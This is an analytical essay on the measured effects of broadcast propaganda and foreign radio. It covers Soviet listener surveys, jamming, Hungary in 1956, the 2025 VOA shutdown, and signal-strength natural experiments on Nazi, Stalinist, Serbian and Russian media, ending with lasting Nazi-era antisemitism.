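The weekly figures are almost identical, but they are not directly comparable because the Soviet survey covered only cities, where people listened more. A traveller estimate for cities alone would have been well above 25.7%, so either the traveller surveys overstated regular listening or some people hid it from a Soviet institute. The 1990 polls also found a Radio Liberty audience about a quarter to a third smaller than the station's researchers estimated, although the two sources covered somewhat different populations and some respondents may still have been wary of naming that station.

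The survey methods had different weaknesses, but they all showed a very large audience. After the failed coup of August 1991, the polling firm Vox Populi asked 1,000 people what they had listened to during the crisis, and 30% named Radio Liberty.

The disagreement about music is more important for judging influence. The Soviet researchers reached many teenagers and students, while the young people allowed abroad were probably unusual for their age. If most of the audience tuned in at least partly for music, the number of listeners overstates how many people were interested in the news. Still, 45% of the Soviet institute's sample sought news and information. When asked about Western stations' reports, 37% said they trusted them at least partly, 32% did not, and the rest had no opinion.

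For Eastern Europe, Johnson (2008), in *Communicating with the World of Islam*, puts the audience at close to half of all adults. Radio Free Europe claimed 53%, a figure that historians have criticised. It has many of the same weaknesses as the Soviet estimates, since the station had to rely on people travelling in the West and had an obvious interest in a high figure. East Europeans travelled more freely than Soviet citizens, so the sample was probably better. But a single percentage for five very different countries is a poor guide to any one of them, and "listening" could mean anything from a nightly habit to a few evenings in a crisis.

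### Reach and jamming

*Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR* (Parta, 2007) estimates that Western radio reached about 25% of Soviet adults in an average week for most of the 1980s. VOA had the largest audience for most of that time, at around 15%. The BBC reached between 5% and 10%, and Deutsche Welle about 5% until its audience began to shrink in 1986. Radio Liberty rose from about 7% in 1980 to 10% in 1985 and stayed there until late 1988.

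These numbers are probably accurate to within several points. The first estimate for VOA, from about 2,000 interviews in 1970–1972, was 23%. Later estimates were 19% in the next survey and 15% by the end of the decade. Parta could not tell how much of the fall was real and how much came from better sampling.

The Soviet government jammed the broadcasts, transmitting noise or another programme on the same frequency to drown them out. Jamming of VOA and the BBC began in 1948 and stopped or restarted as relations with the West changed. Both stations were free of it, for instance, from 1973 to August 1980 and again from 1987. The government jammed Radio Liberty without a break from its first day on the air until November 1988.

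Listeners found ways around jamming. Some added short-wave bands that Soviet factories left off their radios, some listened at dusk, when jamming worked less well, and some drove to their country cottages to get away from the city transmitters. But jamming did reduce listening. In a survey from the early 1980s, 51% of listeners said they tuned in less often than before August 1980. Much of this loss does not appear in weekly reach, which was about 25% in both 1980 and 1989. But the average listener tuned in 2.2 times a week in 1980, when only Radio Liberty was jammed, and 3.4 times in 1989, when no station was.

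At its height, the jamming network cost considerably more than the broadcasts it was meant to block. The Soviet leadership evidently feared the stations, as it feared Western books, but it may have been wrong about their effect.

After the jamming of Radio Liberty stopped, the station's weekly reach rose from 10% in 1988 to 16.8% in the second half of 1989, or about 35 million people. Total listening to Western radio rose only slightly, because most of the new audience came from other Western stations. About 16% of Radio Liberty's audience in 1989 had never listened to it before. The end of jamming therefore gave relatively few people their first contact with Western news.

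### What listeners believed

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Western stations reported it in detail. For a week the Soviet media reported only that a foreign plane had violated the border, then called the flight a deliberate American provocation. Over the next two months Parta's interviewers discussed the incident with 274 Soviet travellers. Among those who did not listen to Western radio, 80% accepted the Soviet version, compared with 18% of listeners. More than half of the listeners believed the Western stations, and another 30% did not know what to believe.

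A gap of 62 percentage points is very large, but some of it must come from selection. Parta's team sorted urban adults into five types by their answers to questions about free speech, dissent, legality, emigration and racial tolerance. The most critical group, called liberals, made up 13% of the total, and 79% of them listened to Western radio. Moderates made up 29% of the total, and 40% of them listened, compared with 10% of hardliners.

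These figures allow a rough estimate of the gap that selection alone might produce between listeners and non-listeners. Liberals made up a third of the audience, which implies that about 31% of urban adults listened. Liberals and moderates together were then about 71% of listeners and 29% of non-listeners. If the radio had no effect, and every liberal and moderate rejected the Soviet story while everyone else accepted it, 71% of non-listeners would still have accepted it, compared with 29% of listeners, a gap of 42 points.

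Real people are less uniform, so their general outlook would probably explain less than that. The broadcasts therefore probably did make a difference in this case. The obvious reason is that, for a week, Western radio was almost the only source of the facts. The size of the effect is unknown, particularly with only 274 respondents.

Listeners and non-listeners differed much less on other subjects. Between July 1982 and December 1983, interviewers asked 2,983 travellers whether the danger of nuclear war had grown, and 56% of each group said yes. The Soviet press covered the subject heavily, so people could learn about it without foreign radio. Western radio also won little support for Solidarity, the independent Polish trade union. Of the Soviet travellers questioned in 1980 and 1981, 47% opposed the union and 26% supported it. Parta (2007) suggests that the broadcasts had limited success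 because people felt threatened and the Soviet media played on their fears.

Radio's effect on opinion of the war in Afghanistan is harder to judge. In 1984 about a quarter of urban adults approved of Soviet policy there, another quarter disapproved, and the rest were ambivalent or had no opinion. By 1988, 37% of the travellers thought the policy had failed. Parta says Western radio helped people form opinions about the war that differed from the official ones. That may well be right, but over the same years casualties mounted and the Soviet press began to write about the war more openly, so opinion would probably have turned somewhat against it even without foreign broadcasts.

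The surveys showed that a broadcaster could put off people who agreed with it. Some opponents of the war in Afghanistan thought Radio Liberty sounded pleased when it reported the deaths of Soviet soldiers. After Parta told the Russian service about this, its tone became more sympathetic and the complaints almost disappeared.

### Did radio mainly speak to people who already agreed?

In *Some Observations on the Impact of Western Broadcasting to the USSR* (2007), Parta warns that high correlations "are not proof of causality". He accepts that before the late 1980s, Western radio may have done little more than reinforce the views of the roughly one in eight urban adults who were already very critical of the Soviet system. He thinks this still mattered because the broadcasts informed these critics and kept them hopeful. He also argues that without the radio, moderates might never have begun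 to think critically, and that change became possible when moderates and liberals found common ground under Mikhail Gorbachev.

The surveys cannot establish the crucial claim, which is about moderates. The interviewers met each traveller only once, so they could not tell whether moderates became critical before or after they started listening. A later study of Radio Liberty and the 1991 Russian election gets closer to an answer by using chance variation in signal strength.

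Listeners may also have passed on what they heard. *Western Radio's Place in the USSR Media Environment* (Parta, 2007), a study of 4,496 urban travellers, found that people who relied on Western radio also tended to rely on word of mouth. If news from the radio spread through conversation, some "non-listeners" received it secondhand, and comparing them with listeners would understate radio's effect. But the news would not have spread very far if liberals mainly talked to other liberals.

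### Pressure on the Soviet media

The stations could also have affected people who never heard them, by forcing the Soviet media to compete. In July 1965 an article in the party journal *Kommunist* warned that hostile propagandists were using foreign radio to spread alien views, and other press articles then urged the Soviet media to improve their news. The domestic station Mayak, founded in 1964, mixed frequent news with popular music on the Western model. The authorities also used its signal to jam VOA and the BBC. Soviet television launched a livelier news programme, *Vremya*, in 1968, and in 1987 it added more live programmes, a breakfast show and a late-night bulletin for younger viewers.

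Parta believes foreign competition also kept Soviet journalists closer to the facts, because they could no longer assume they would be the first to report a story. This is quite plausible, but a survey of listeners would largely miss it. If competition made the news more honest for everyone, listeners and non-listeners would become more alike, and the measured effect of radio would shrink even though its influence had grown.

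The evidence that foreign radio pushed Soviet broadcasters to improve their programmes is mostly timing and what officials wrote. Television was spreading quickly in the 1960s, and Soviet broadcasters had their own reasons to make better programmes. Parta himself calls foreign radio one of several causes. Soviet media also drew listeners away from Western radio as they became livelier under Gorbachev. Western radio's weekly reach fell from 25.6% in 1985 to 18.9% in 1986, then recovered when the jamming ended.

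### Hungary in 1956

The most serious charge against the stations is that they helped get people killed. In October 1956 Hungarians rose against their communist government, and from 4 November Soviet troops crushed the revolt. About 2,500 Hungarians died and some 200,000 fled. Critics accused Radio Free Europe's Hungarian service of encouraging the rebels to fight on in the hope of American help, which the US government did not intend to send.

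William Griffith, the station's political adviser, reviewed the scripts soon afterwards. He thought most had followed policy, but he found some serious lapses. Several programmes gave the rebels military advice. On 4 November a press review repeated a British newspaper's prediction that if the Hungarians held out for a few days, the pressure on Washington to send military help would become irresistible. The service had also attacked Imre Nagy, the reforming communist who led the government during the revolt.

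The station's defenders reply that no broadcast is known to have promised American troops. The West German government, which had the power to close the station, investigated. In January 1957 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer cleared the station of making such a promise but conceded that some remarks could have been misinterpreted. The revolt also had causes inside Hungary, and American politicians had talked for years about the "liberation" of Eastern Europe, so rebels could have expected help without hearing the Hungarian service.

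These replies answer the accusation that the station started the revolt. They are less convincing about whether it prolonged the fighting, because a rebel deciding whether to surrender could have taken a hopeful press review as a promise. The broadcasters were mostly exiles, and Semelin's *Freedom Over the Airwaves* (2015) identifies losing touch with conditions in the target country as a constant risk of this kind of radio. In Hungary, misjudging the audience had unusually serious consequences.

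Many Hungarian refugees later told interviewers that Western broadcasts had led them to expect help. Their testimony is weak evidence of the effect on the country as a whole, since refugees were not typical Hungarians and were recalling events after a terrible defeat. But the evidence that radio helped to end communism has similar weaknesses, and anyone who accepts it can hardly dismiss what the refugees said. The station tightened its control over scripts after 1956, which suggests that its managers took the criticism seriously.

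### Radio Sawa and Alhurra

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States expanded its broadcasting to the Arab world. In 2002 Radio Sawa replaced VOA's Arabic service, broadcasting Arabic and Western pop songs and short news bulletins for listeners under 30. Alhurra, a satellite television channel, followed in 2004. Supporters of such efforts often looked back to the Cold War, and Shultz, Ajami and colleagues (2008) drew on that experience in a report on communicating with the Muslim world.

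Surveys commissioned for the American broadcasters soon found large audiences, especially for Radio Sawa among young people, but opinion of the United States did not improve. The communication scholar Mohammed el-Nawawy surveyed 394 students in five Arab countries and territories who had all used the stations, and reported in 2006 that their attitudes to American foreign policy had worsened slightly since they began using them.

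El-Nawawy's results show that a station can attract an audience without earning its goodwill. They do not show that the stations did harm, because he had no comparison group, students are not typical of a country, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq would have damaged opinion of the United States whatever was on the radio. Soviet listeners had been looking for news that their own media withheld, while Arab viewers could already watch Al Jazeera and other satellite channels that reported on their region at length. People could enjoy the music on an American station, but the station gave them little reason to change their minds about American policy.

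### The silence since 2025

On 14 March 2025 President Trump ordered the US Agency for Global Media, which runs VOA and funds Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, to shrink to the legal minimum. Managers put almost all of VOA's staff on leave the next day, and most of its programmes stopped. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty sued over its grant and stayed on the air with a reduced service. Alhurra laid off most of its staff and stopped regular television broadcasting that spring.

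The lawsuits are still going on. In November 2026 a federal appeals court held that Kari Lake, whom the administration had put in charge of the agency, acted unlawfully when she tried to fire VOA's director, Michael Abramowitz (Katz, 2026, *Appeals Court Rules Kari Lake Illegally Fired Voice of America Director*). *Lake not allowed to fire VOA director and 'ignore' congressional statute* (Hoyt, 2026) describes the attempted firing as part of a "massive teardown" of the agency. The ruling concerns the director's job and does not in itself put programmes back on the air. Save VOA, a group campaigning to restore the station, publishes its *Timeline of the VOA shutdown* alongside details of separate cases over the return of employees and the independence of VOA's journalism.

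Nobody seems to have measured how the silence has affected people's beliefs. Counting the lost audience would not be enough, because former listeners may have switched to the BBC or independent websites, as many Soviet listeners switched stations when jamming changed. They may also have turned to their own government's news, which would be a much greater loss.

The cuts offer a chance to find out, because VOA kept or soon restored a few language services, including Persian and Mandarin, while many others stopped broadcasting. Researchers could compare changes in opinion between countries that lost their service and similar countries that kept one, if someone asked the right questions in both before March 2025. But officials kept the services for countries they considered strategically important, where opinion may have been changing differently anyway.

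## What accidents of signal strength reveal about broadcasts

Surveys could not separate the effect of Cold War radio from pre-existing differences between listeners and non-listeners. Economists and political scientists have since partly solved this problem with natural experiments that compare people who happen to be in range of a station with similar people just out of range. If the two groups vote or act differently, the station is probably the cause.

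### How the method works

Television and FM radio signals travel in nearly straight lines, so a hill can leave one village with only noise while the next has perfect reception. Short waves bounce off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere which changes with daylight, the seasons and sunspots, so a distant town may hear a station clearly one month and barely at all the next. Long waves follow the ground, and their range depends on how well the soil conducts electricity. Researchers use a computer program to combine these facts with the position and power of the transmitters and predict the signal in each district.

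Researchers then use the predicted signal as their measure of exposure. Measuring actual listening would reintroduce selection, because people choose their programmes but hardly ever choose their home for its reception. The drawback is that this method counts everyone in range as exposed, whether or not they tuned in. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2009), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, report that 73% of respondents in a Russian survey could receive the independent channel NTV in 1999 and 61% watched it. As with the persuasion rate, the effect on people who watched must therefore be somewhat larger than the average effect on everyone in range.

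The comparison itself is usually a regression, an equation that estimates the effect of one thing while holding others constant. Mehmood, Prokhorskoy and Voth (2026), in *Transmitting Terror*, a study of Soviet radio and arrests, use a typical one. In slightly simplified form it is

y = β × signal + γX + α + δ + ε

where

- y is the outcome in one place in one year, such as the logarithm of the number of arrests;
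- β is the effect of a stronger signal, which the researchers want to know;
- X stands for other things that change over time, such as the local electricity supply, and γ for their effects;
- α is a constant for each place, which absorbs everything about it that stays the same;
- δ is a constant for each year, which absorbs changes common to the whole country;
- ε is whatever remains.

With α and δ in the equation, β shows whether arrests rose faster than elsewhere when a place's signal improved. A study of a single election cannot include α, because it has only one observation of each place. It has to compare different places and rely on the measured characteristics in X to capture the important differences between them.

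All of this assumes that the signal is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. But hilly villages may be poorer, and a government may build transmitters where it expects trouble. Researchers check whether the signal predicts things it could not have caused, such as how a district voted before the station opened. They also run placebo tests, which repeat the analysis with a signal that should have no effect. If a station in a language nobody there understands also seems to change votes, something about the terrain probably explains the result.

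Even a perfect comparison between areas with strong and weak signals would miss news that spreads by word of mouth and any pressure the broadcasts put on domestic media everywhere to improve. The listener surveys miss these effects too.

### Radio Liberty and the 1991 Russian election

In June 1991 Russians elected a president for the first time. In a 2016 doctoral thesis, *Essays on political economy*, Garcia-Arenas used variation in the ionosphere to predict how well each electoral district could receive Radio Liberty. Where the signal was stronger, Boris Yeltsin did better and the communists did worse, and chance is unlikely to explain either difference. Garcia-Arenas supports the result with placebo exercises and survey evidence.

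This is better evidence than interviews with travellers could give. It suggests that the station did more than encourage convinced opponents of the system, most of whom would presumably have voted for Yeltsin anyway. It is less clear that listeners changed their minds about communism. Some may have disliked it for years and learned from the radio that Yeltsin was a serious alternative, which they could not easily have learned from domestic media. According to The Moscow Times' *On This Day in 1991 Boris Yeltsin Elected President* (2019), only a few publications and one television channel covered Yeltsin favourably, and interference blocked that channel in many parts of Russia.

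Radio Liberty almost certainly did not decide the election. Yeltsin won 58.6% of the vote, 8.6 points more than the half he needed to win outright. Suppose the station reached 16.8% of voters, the share of Soviet adults it reached weekly in late 1989, and that half of them would have voted for someone else without it. Converting all of that half would have added 8.4 points, slightly less than his margin. The audience may have been larger by 1991, but even if the station reached 30% of voters, it would have had to convert 57% of the listeners who would otherwise have voted for someone else. That is far above the persuasion rates that studies of partisan media usually find.

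### The BBC in occupied Italy

German forces occupied much of Italy from 1943 to 1945, and Italian partisans fought them and their fascist allies. The BBC's Italian service, known as Radio Londra, broadcast news and encouragement for everyone. It also sent coded messages that told particular partisan groups when to expect an air-drop or air raid.

In *War of the Waves*, Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues (2020) predicted the BBC signal in each Italian municipality for each month. No monthly record of resistance exists, so they counted violent reprisals by the Germans and fascists against partisans and civilians. When the signal improved by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread around an average, reprisals rose by almost three times relative to the monthly average. Reprisals were presumably rare in any one town and month, so even this large increase may mean few events.

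Gagliarducci and colleagues conclude that the BBC helped existing fighters to coordinate but did little to turn the population against the regime. Only the current month's signal had an effect. The effect was stronger when a nearby city was about to be liberated, and weaker while Allied aircraft were bombing fixed German targets, perhaps because the BBC had warned partisans to keep away. Neither the fascist station nor an Allied station in the liberated south, both of which mainly broadcast propaganda, had any visible effect.

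The evidence for coordination is more convincing than the evidence against persuasion, because a comparison from month to month can detect only quick effects. The Italian service had been on the air since 1939, and a listener it had slowly turned against Mussolini would not have become a fascist again during a month of poor reception. To look for a slower effect, Gagliarducci and colleagues compared the total signal over the occupation with the results of the 1946 elections and found no relationship. They acknowledge that this test is less secure than the monthly one. Still, if years of listening to a trusted foreign station had changed many people's politics, some trace would probably have appeared in those votes.

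### The BBC and Allied bombing in Germany

Germans risked prison or even death for listening to the BBC, and estimates of how many listened vary widely. *Bombs, Broadcasts, and Betrayal at the Home Front* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2016) cites a Gestapo estimate of 1 million listeners and a BBC estimate of 10 to 15 million, though both organisations had an interest in the answer.

The same researchers studied treason cases before the People's Court, a special Nazi court, to see whether bombing and broadcasts together produced opposition. According to VoxEU's *How Allied bombing and propaganda undermined German morale during WWII*, the data cover 640 cases involving 2,000 defendants, as well as bombing in 1,024 places. The alleged crimes ranged from defeatist remarks to the plot to kill Hitler.

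In *Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance* (2020), Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues used daily winds over German cities to isolate accidental differences in bombing. Doubling the volume of bombs raised the number of resistance cases by 4.8%, and the effect was larger where people could receive the BBC. If the signal had been one standard deviation better, the Allies could have produced the same amount of opposition with 25.3% less bombing. That much bombing accounts for only about 2% of the cases, since doubling the bombs adds only 4.8%.

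Radio without bombing had a "rather limited" effect, probably because bombs confirmed the news. A German who heard from London that the war was going badly could dismiss the report as enemy propaganda until Allied aircraft appeared overhead.

Treason cases are an awkward measure of this because the Nazis could treat listening to the BBC as treason in itself. A better signal might therefore have led to more cases simply because more people listened. Adena and colleagues report that extra policing after air raids does not explain the effect of bombing, but that doesn't rule out that more people got into trouble for listening where reception was better.

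### German radio before and after the Nazis took it over

The Nazis' own broadcasts had larger effects, and they are unusually good evidence because control of the radio changed in 1933. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Adena, Enikolopov and three other economists compared districts with good and poor reception during the last years of the Weimar Republic and the early years of the dictatorship. Before 1933 the radio carried news that favoured the democratic government, and support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could receive it. After Hitler became chancellor at the end of January 1933, the stations began to campaign for him, and radio helped the Nazis in the election five weeks later.

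The transmitters and hills were much the same in both periods. If districts with good reception had voted against the Nazis for some unrelated reason, such as having more industrial workers, that reason should still have applied in March 1933. The reversal is strong evidence that the content of the broadcasts mattered. It is weaker evidence that the broadcasts changed what people believed, because the Nazis fought that election with arrests and street violence as well as speeches, and intimidation may have been more effective in some districts than others.

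After the Nazis had consolidated power, radio helped them recruit party members and led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities. Antisemitic broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism, but they reduced antisemitic acts where antisemitism had historically been weak. Early results that Adena and colleagues presented in 2016 suggest something similar for the war years. Better reception of German radio went with more treason cases, mainly in districts where relatively few people had voted for the Nazis in 1933.

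### Soviet radio and Stalin's terror

A broadcast can also change a society without changing what anyone believes. In the 1920s and 1930s the Soviet government built a network of long-wave transmitters that sent its programmes to loudspeakers in workplaces, communal flats and streets. Gehlbach notes in *Radio and Repression in Stalin's Soviet Union* that most households could receive only one station. Their sets had no volume control, so many people turned the loudspeaker off at night.

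Mehmood and colleagues compared the predicted signal strength in 717 counties between 1920 and 1940 with a database of about two million victims of political repression. A signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with about 40% more arrests and made people under arrest about 20% more likely to be executed. A stronger signal made no difference if it was still too weak to hear, as one would expect if the programmes themselves mattered.

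The government could have placed transmitters where it planned to make arrests, so Mehmood and colleagues isolated the part of the signal that depended on the ground it crossed. A Soviet radio journal from 1931 shows that planners assumed the same average ground conditions everywhere and drew each station's coverage as a circle, so they could hardly have exploited differences in the ground.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The paper gives an effect of 0.0081 log points per decibel and a standard deviation of 4.215 decibels, which together imply about 3.5% more arrests, not 40%. A misplaced decimal point would explain the discrepancy, since a standard deviation of about 42 decibels would give 40%.

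The paper also compares two neighbouring counties with similar populations. In 1937 Kansk had 254 recorded cases, while Krasnoyarsk, which had a much weaker signal, had 64. By the paper's own estimate, the difference in signal would account for only about 24% more cases in Kansk, so most of the fourfold gap must have come from something else.

Mehmood and colleagues think radio helped repression mainly by giving officials across the country the same message about whom to look for and making it easier for Moscow to supervise them. The effect was largest far from Moscow and Leningrad, and small near labour camps, where the state already had a strong presence. It grew after 1931, when a single committee took control of broadcasting. In regions with better reception, officers of the NKVD, the secret police, were also more likely to be arrested or demoted, and fewer local people joined the force.

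None of this measures belief, and persuasion may have played a part. Broadcasts that warned of saboteurs could have frightened people into denouncing their neighbours, which would also have led to more arrests. About 35% of victims in the quarter of places with the best reception later had their sentences reversed, compared with 25% in the quarter with the worst. Mehmood and colleagues take this as a sign that radio led to the arrest of more innocent people. Gehlbach doubts that the victims whom later authorities cleared were any less "guilty" than the rest.

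The paper also estimates that radio accounted for 150,000 to 200,000 of roughly 725,000 executions. It extrapolates this national total from a comparison between counties, which is risky because Moscow often gave regions targets that worked as quotas. If radio led police in one county to fill more of a fixed quota, police in another may have made fewer arrests. Radio would then have raised the national total by much less than the comparison implies.

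These doubts don't undermine the broader point that a campaign could fail to convince people and still do them enormous harm. Soviet radio seems to have made repression easier, although theories of dictatorship generally assume, as Gehlbach points out, that a government that persuades its citizens needs less repression.

### Serbian radio in Croatian villages

Some of the clearest effects come from programmes people overheard. Croatia and Serbia fought a war from 1991 to 1995. More than a decade later, Serbian public radio still carried nationalist material, and its signal crossed the border into some Croatian villages. The two languages are so similar that Croats could follow the broadcasts easily.

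DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2012), in *Cross-border Media and Nationalism*, used an ordinary radio to test reception of Serbian stations in 139 Croatian villages, and calculated the signal strength for all 417 villages within 75 kilometres of the border. They also asked people in the street whether they listened. Of those who could receive Serbian radio, 78% listened at least occasionally, and half listened at least several times a month. Croatian media experts thought many tuned in for singers from the old Yugoslavia and heard the political content as well.

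In the 2007 election, extreme Croatian nationalist parties did better in villages that received Serbian radio. These villages were also more likely to have anti-Serb graffiti in the centre. A station that promoted Serbian nationalism had apparently made some Croats more nationalistic. The persuasion rate was 3% to 4%, lower than most studies find when media reach their intended audience. The moderate nationalist party lost votes in the same villages, and by some estimates the social democrats gained, so the broadcasts may have both divided the electorate and moved part of it to the right.

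The placebo tests support this explanation. Hungarian radio also crosses into the area, but very few Croats understand it, and it had no effect on votes. Two popular Croatian stations had no effect either. If villages with good reception had been more nationalistic for some other reason, these signals should also have appeared to affect votes.

DellaVigna and colleagues then ran an experiment with 80 ethnic Croatian students in Vukovar, a town that had suffered badly in the war. They randomly assigned the students to hear Croatian radio alone, or mixed with either Serbian public radio or a more neutral private Serbian station. Both groups that heard Serbian radio became more hostile to Serbs, and the public station had the larger effect. Attitudes to Bosnians and Hungarians did not change. Support for extreme parties also rose, but not by enough to rule out chance. Unlike voting data, the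 experiment measured attitudes directly, but only immediately after the students had listened. The village evidence suggests that repeated exposure can affect behaviour outside a laboratory.

### West German television in East Germany

West German television reached most of East Germany, but parts of the Dresden district lay too deep in the Elbe valley to receive it. In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), Kern and Hainmueller used surveys that East German researchers had kept secret to compare people with and without reception. Those who watched Western television were more satisfied with life in East Germany and with its communist government. Many people in the West had assumed that a nightly view of a richer and freer country would undermine that government.

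Gagliarducci and colleagues, who cite the study, attribute the effect mostly to how entertaining the programmes were. Western films and quiz shows made life under communism less dull for viewers. A foreign programme may therefore make its audience more willing to tolerate the system its makers oppose.

The comparison depends heavily on the area around Dresden, a small part of the country, so anything else unusual about that area could have affected the result. Respondents may also have hidden their real opinions, although that would matter only if people with Western television hid them more. Viewers' greater contentment did not save the government, which collapsed in 1989.

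*A Tear in the Iron Curtain* (Bursztyn and Cantoni, 2016) found that after reunification, people in areas that had received Western television spent more on the kinds of goods it had advertised, but their total spending was no higher. Years of exposure had changed which products people bought, but apparently not how much they wanted to consume. This was a modest effect for such long exposure, though there may have been lasting effects on other parts of life.

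### Independent television in Russia in 1999

The largest effect on votes in this group of studies comes from NTV, a domestic channel in Russia. In December 1999, it was the country's only national television channel independent of the government, and about three quarters of the population could receive it. In the published version of their study, Enikolopov and colleagues (2011) found that access to NTV cut the vote for the government party by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points, and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

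Russian voters were unusually open to influence at the time. The government party, Unity, was only a few months old. In the survey that Enikolopov and colleagues used, 11% of respondents who named a party before the election intended to vote for Unity. After the election, 28% of those who reported a vote said they had chosen it. The two groups were not identical, but such a large rise suggests that many people had not made up their minds. Television probably has much less influence on voters who have supported the same party for twenty years.

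In the working paper, Enikolopov and colleagues found that NTV had less effect on people who knew more about politics or used other sources of political news. It had more effect on retired people, who watched more television. Among people who had stated the same voting intentions a month earlier, those who watched NTV were also more likely to vote for the opposition. This comparison reduces the problem of selection, although viewers and non-viewers may still have differed in other ways.

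### Why prior opinion matters

In both cases of backlash, in Germany and Croatia, listeners heard a message that offended their existing beliefs or reminded them of an enemy. An average can hide this kind of backlash. If a broadcast moves half a country 4 points towards its message and the other half 3 points away, the average change is half a point, and a researcher might conclude that almost nothing happened, even though the country is 7 points more divided.

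Access to other information also seems to matter. NTV, which reported things that government channels left out, influenced people least when they had other sources. In Germany the BBC had more influence where bombing gave listeners independent evidence that its news was true. None of these studies shows a foreign station converting a hostile population by words alone. Radio Liberty comes closest, but by 1991 many Russians were already looking for an alternative to communist rule.

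### What behaviour can show about belief

Most of these researchers measured behaviour because nobody had asked people about their beliefs, or because people could not have answered safely. But behaviour can change while belief stays the same. A partisan can act on a coded message without changing any opinion. NTV's effect on turnout suggests that some of the government party's losses came from supporters who stayed at home, perhaps disappointed with the party but not converted to another.

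Beliefs can also change without any visible effect on behaviour. A German who had lost faith in Hitler would usually have done nothing about it, since a careless remark could lead to a death sentence. Treason cases record only the few people who acted or spoke and got caught. A broadcast could have persuaded many others without adding a case, so a small effect on resistance is weak evidence of a small effect on belief. Election results can instead overstate a change in belief, because a slight shift in opinion can produce a large change in results when an election is close or a party is new.

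### Why published effects may be too large

Journals are more likely to publish a striking result than a null one, which exaggerates the published effects from small studies. Suppose a station adds 1 point to a party's vote, and a study estimates this effect with a standard error (the typical size of its chance errors) of 1 point. The estimate must be about 2 points or more to be statistically significant, and about one study in six would reach that level by luck. If journals published only those studies, every published estimate would be at least about twice the true effect.

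Researchers can also reasonably measure the signal in different ways, include different controls and leave out particular districts. In one set of estimates from the 2016 presentation by Adena and colleagues, the relationship between BBC reception and German resistance was slightly negative without controls and positive, but only weakly significant, with them. Adding the controls was sensible, but an effect that depends on them is less secure than one that appears in every version.

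Another problem is that neighbouring places share signals, newspapers and local history, so 139 villages provide less information than 139 unrelated ones would. Ignoring this makes a result look more certain than it is. DellaVigna and colleagues correct for it and still find an effect. Mehmood and colleagues do too, although their results become somewhat less certain.

The choice of cases probably matters even more. Researchers study broadcasts that already look important, often at moments of crisis. Besides Nazi Germany and Stalin's terror, the literature that Gagliarducci and colleagues review includes the Rwandan genocide of 1994, in which a popular radio station had a large effect on violence against minorities. Most broadcasts are more ordinary and air in calmer times, and their effects are probably smaller.

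Other errors make a broadcast's effect look smaller than it was. Predicted signals usually do this because they are only rough guides to what people heard, and word of mouth does it too. These errors are unlikely to cancel out the bias from studying the most dramatic cases, so an ordinary campaign will probably have a smaller effect than the published averages.

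## What became of people who grew up inside a campaign

Foreign radio had to compete with everything else its listeners heard. A government that runs the schools, youth groups and press can reach every child for years and keep out most rival views. If campaigns can produce large and lasting changes in belief, those changes should be easiest to find among people who grew up under such a government.

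### Telling upbringing from age

The main difficulty for a cohort study, which compares people born at different times, is that those people also differ in age. If a survey finds that 60-year-olds are more prejudiced than 30-year-olds, the older group may have learned the prejudice as children, or people may become more prejudiced as they age. Repeating the survey later doesn't fully solve the problem, because society will have changed too.

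Researchers can look for an age group that doesn't fit the trend. Ageing is gradual, so if it caused the prejudice, 80-year-olds should be more prejudiced than 60-year-olds. If 60-year-olds are instead the most prejudiced, something about their upbringing is a more likely cause. Researchers can also look for a change in schooling that reached regions in different years, and check whether beliefs in each region changed when the schooling did.

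### Children of the Third Reich

The Nazis put race into every school subject. *Taught to hate* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) quotes an arithmetic exercise that gave the number of Jews in Germany and asked pupils for "the per cent of aliens". Children also had to join the Hitler Youth, whose teaching handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology.

Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used national surveys from 1996 and 2006 to find out whether any of this lasted. They analysed 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities, all with German parents and grandparents. Respondents answered seven questions about Jews on a scale from 1 to 7. Voigtländer and Voth classed respondents as committed anti-Semites if they chose one of the two most hostile answers to each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether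 they are partly responsible for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims for money.

Among people born outside the 1930s, 3.6% met this definition. The share was 5.8 percentage points higher, or about 9.4%, among those born in the 1930s, after allowing for differences such as education and sex. Their average answer across all seven questions was also 0.35 points more hostile than the 3.15 average for everyone else. Ageing does not explain this well, because Germans born before the 1930s were older still but less likely to be committed anti-Semites.

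Some of the gap exists because Germans born after the war are less anti-Semitic in general. Compared only with other people born before 1950, those born in the 1930s were 3.9 points more likely to be committed anti-Semites. Even the larger gap of 5.8 points amounts to a persuasion rate of only about 6% (5.8/96.4), which is no higher than the rates for some television channels. But the television studies mostly measured votes cast soon after exposure, whereas this one measured extreme views that people still held more than fifty years after the campaign ended. The effect lasted alarmingly long, although more than nine in ten of these people schooled under the Nazis were not committed anti-Semites.

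### The missing men and the youngest children

People born in the 1920s fit the pattern less neatly. They also grew up under the Nazis, and many had more years of Nazi teaching than people born in the late 1930s. Both men and women born in the 1920s held more hostile views on average than other Germans, but only the women were more likely to be committed anti-Semites.

Voigtländer and Voth think the most fervent of these men died in the war. Many young fanatics volunteered for the Waffen-SS, the armed branch of the SS, which had particularly high casualties. In places with more anti-Semitic activity, such as attacks on synagogues, fewer men born in the 1920s survived to appear in the surveys.

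This is plausible, and it explains why the women were different, but it requires a very large difference in death rates. Suppose 9.4% of these men were once committed anti-Semites, the same share as among people born in the 1930s. For deaths alone to reduce that share to 3.6%, the committed men must have been about a third as likely as the others to live long enough to be interviewed. Perhaps some of them also changed their minds after fighting and losing, in which case the effect of Nazi teaching was less permanent than it looks.

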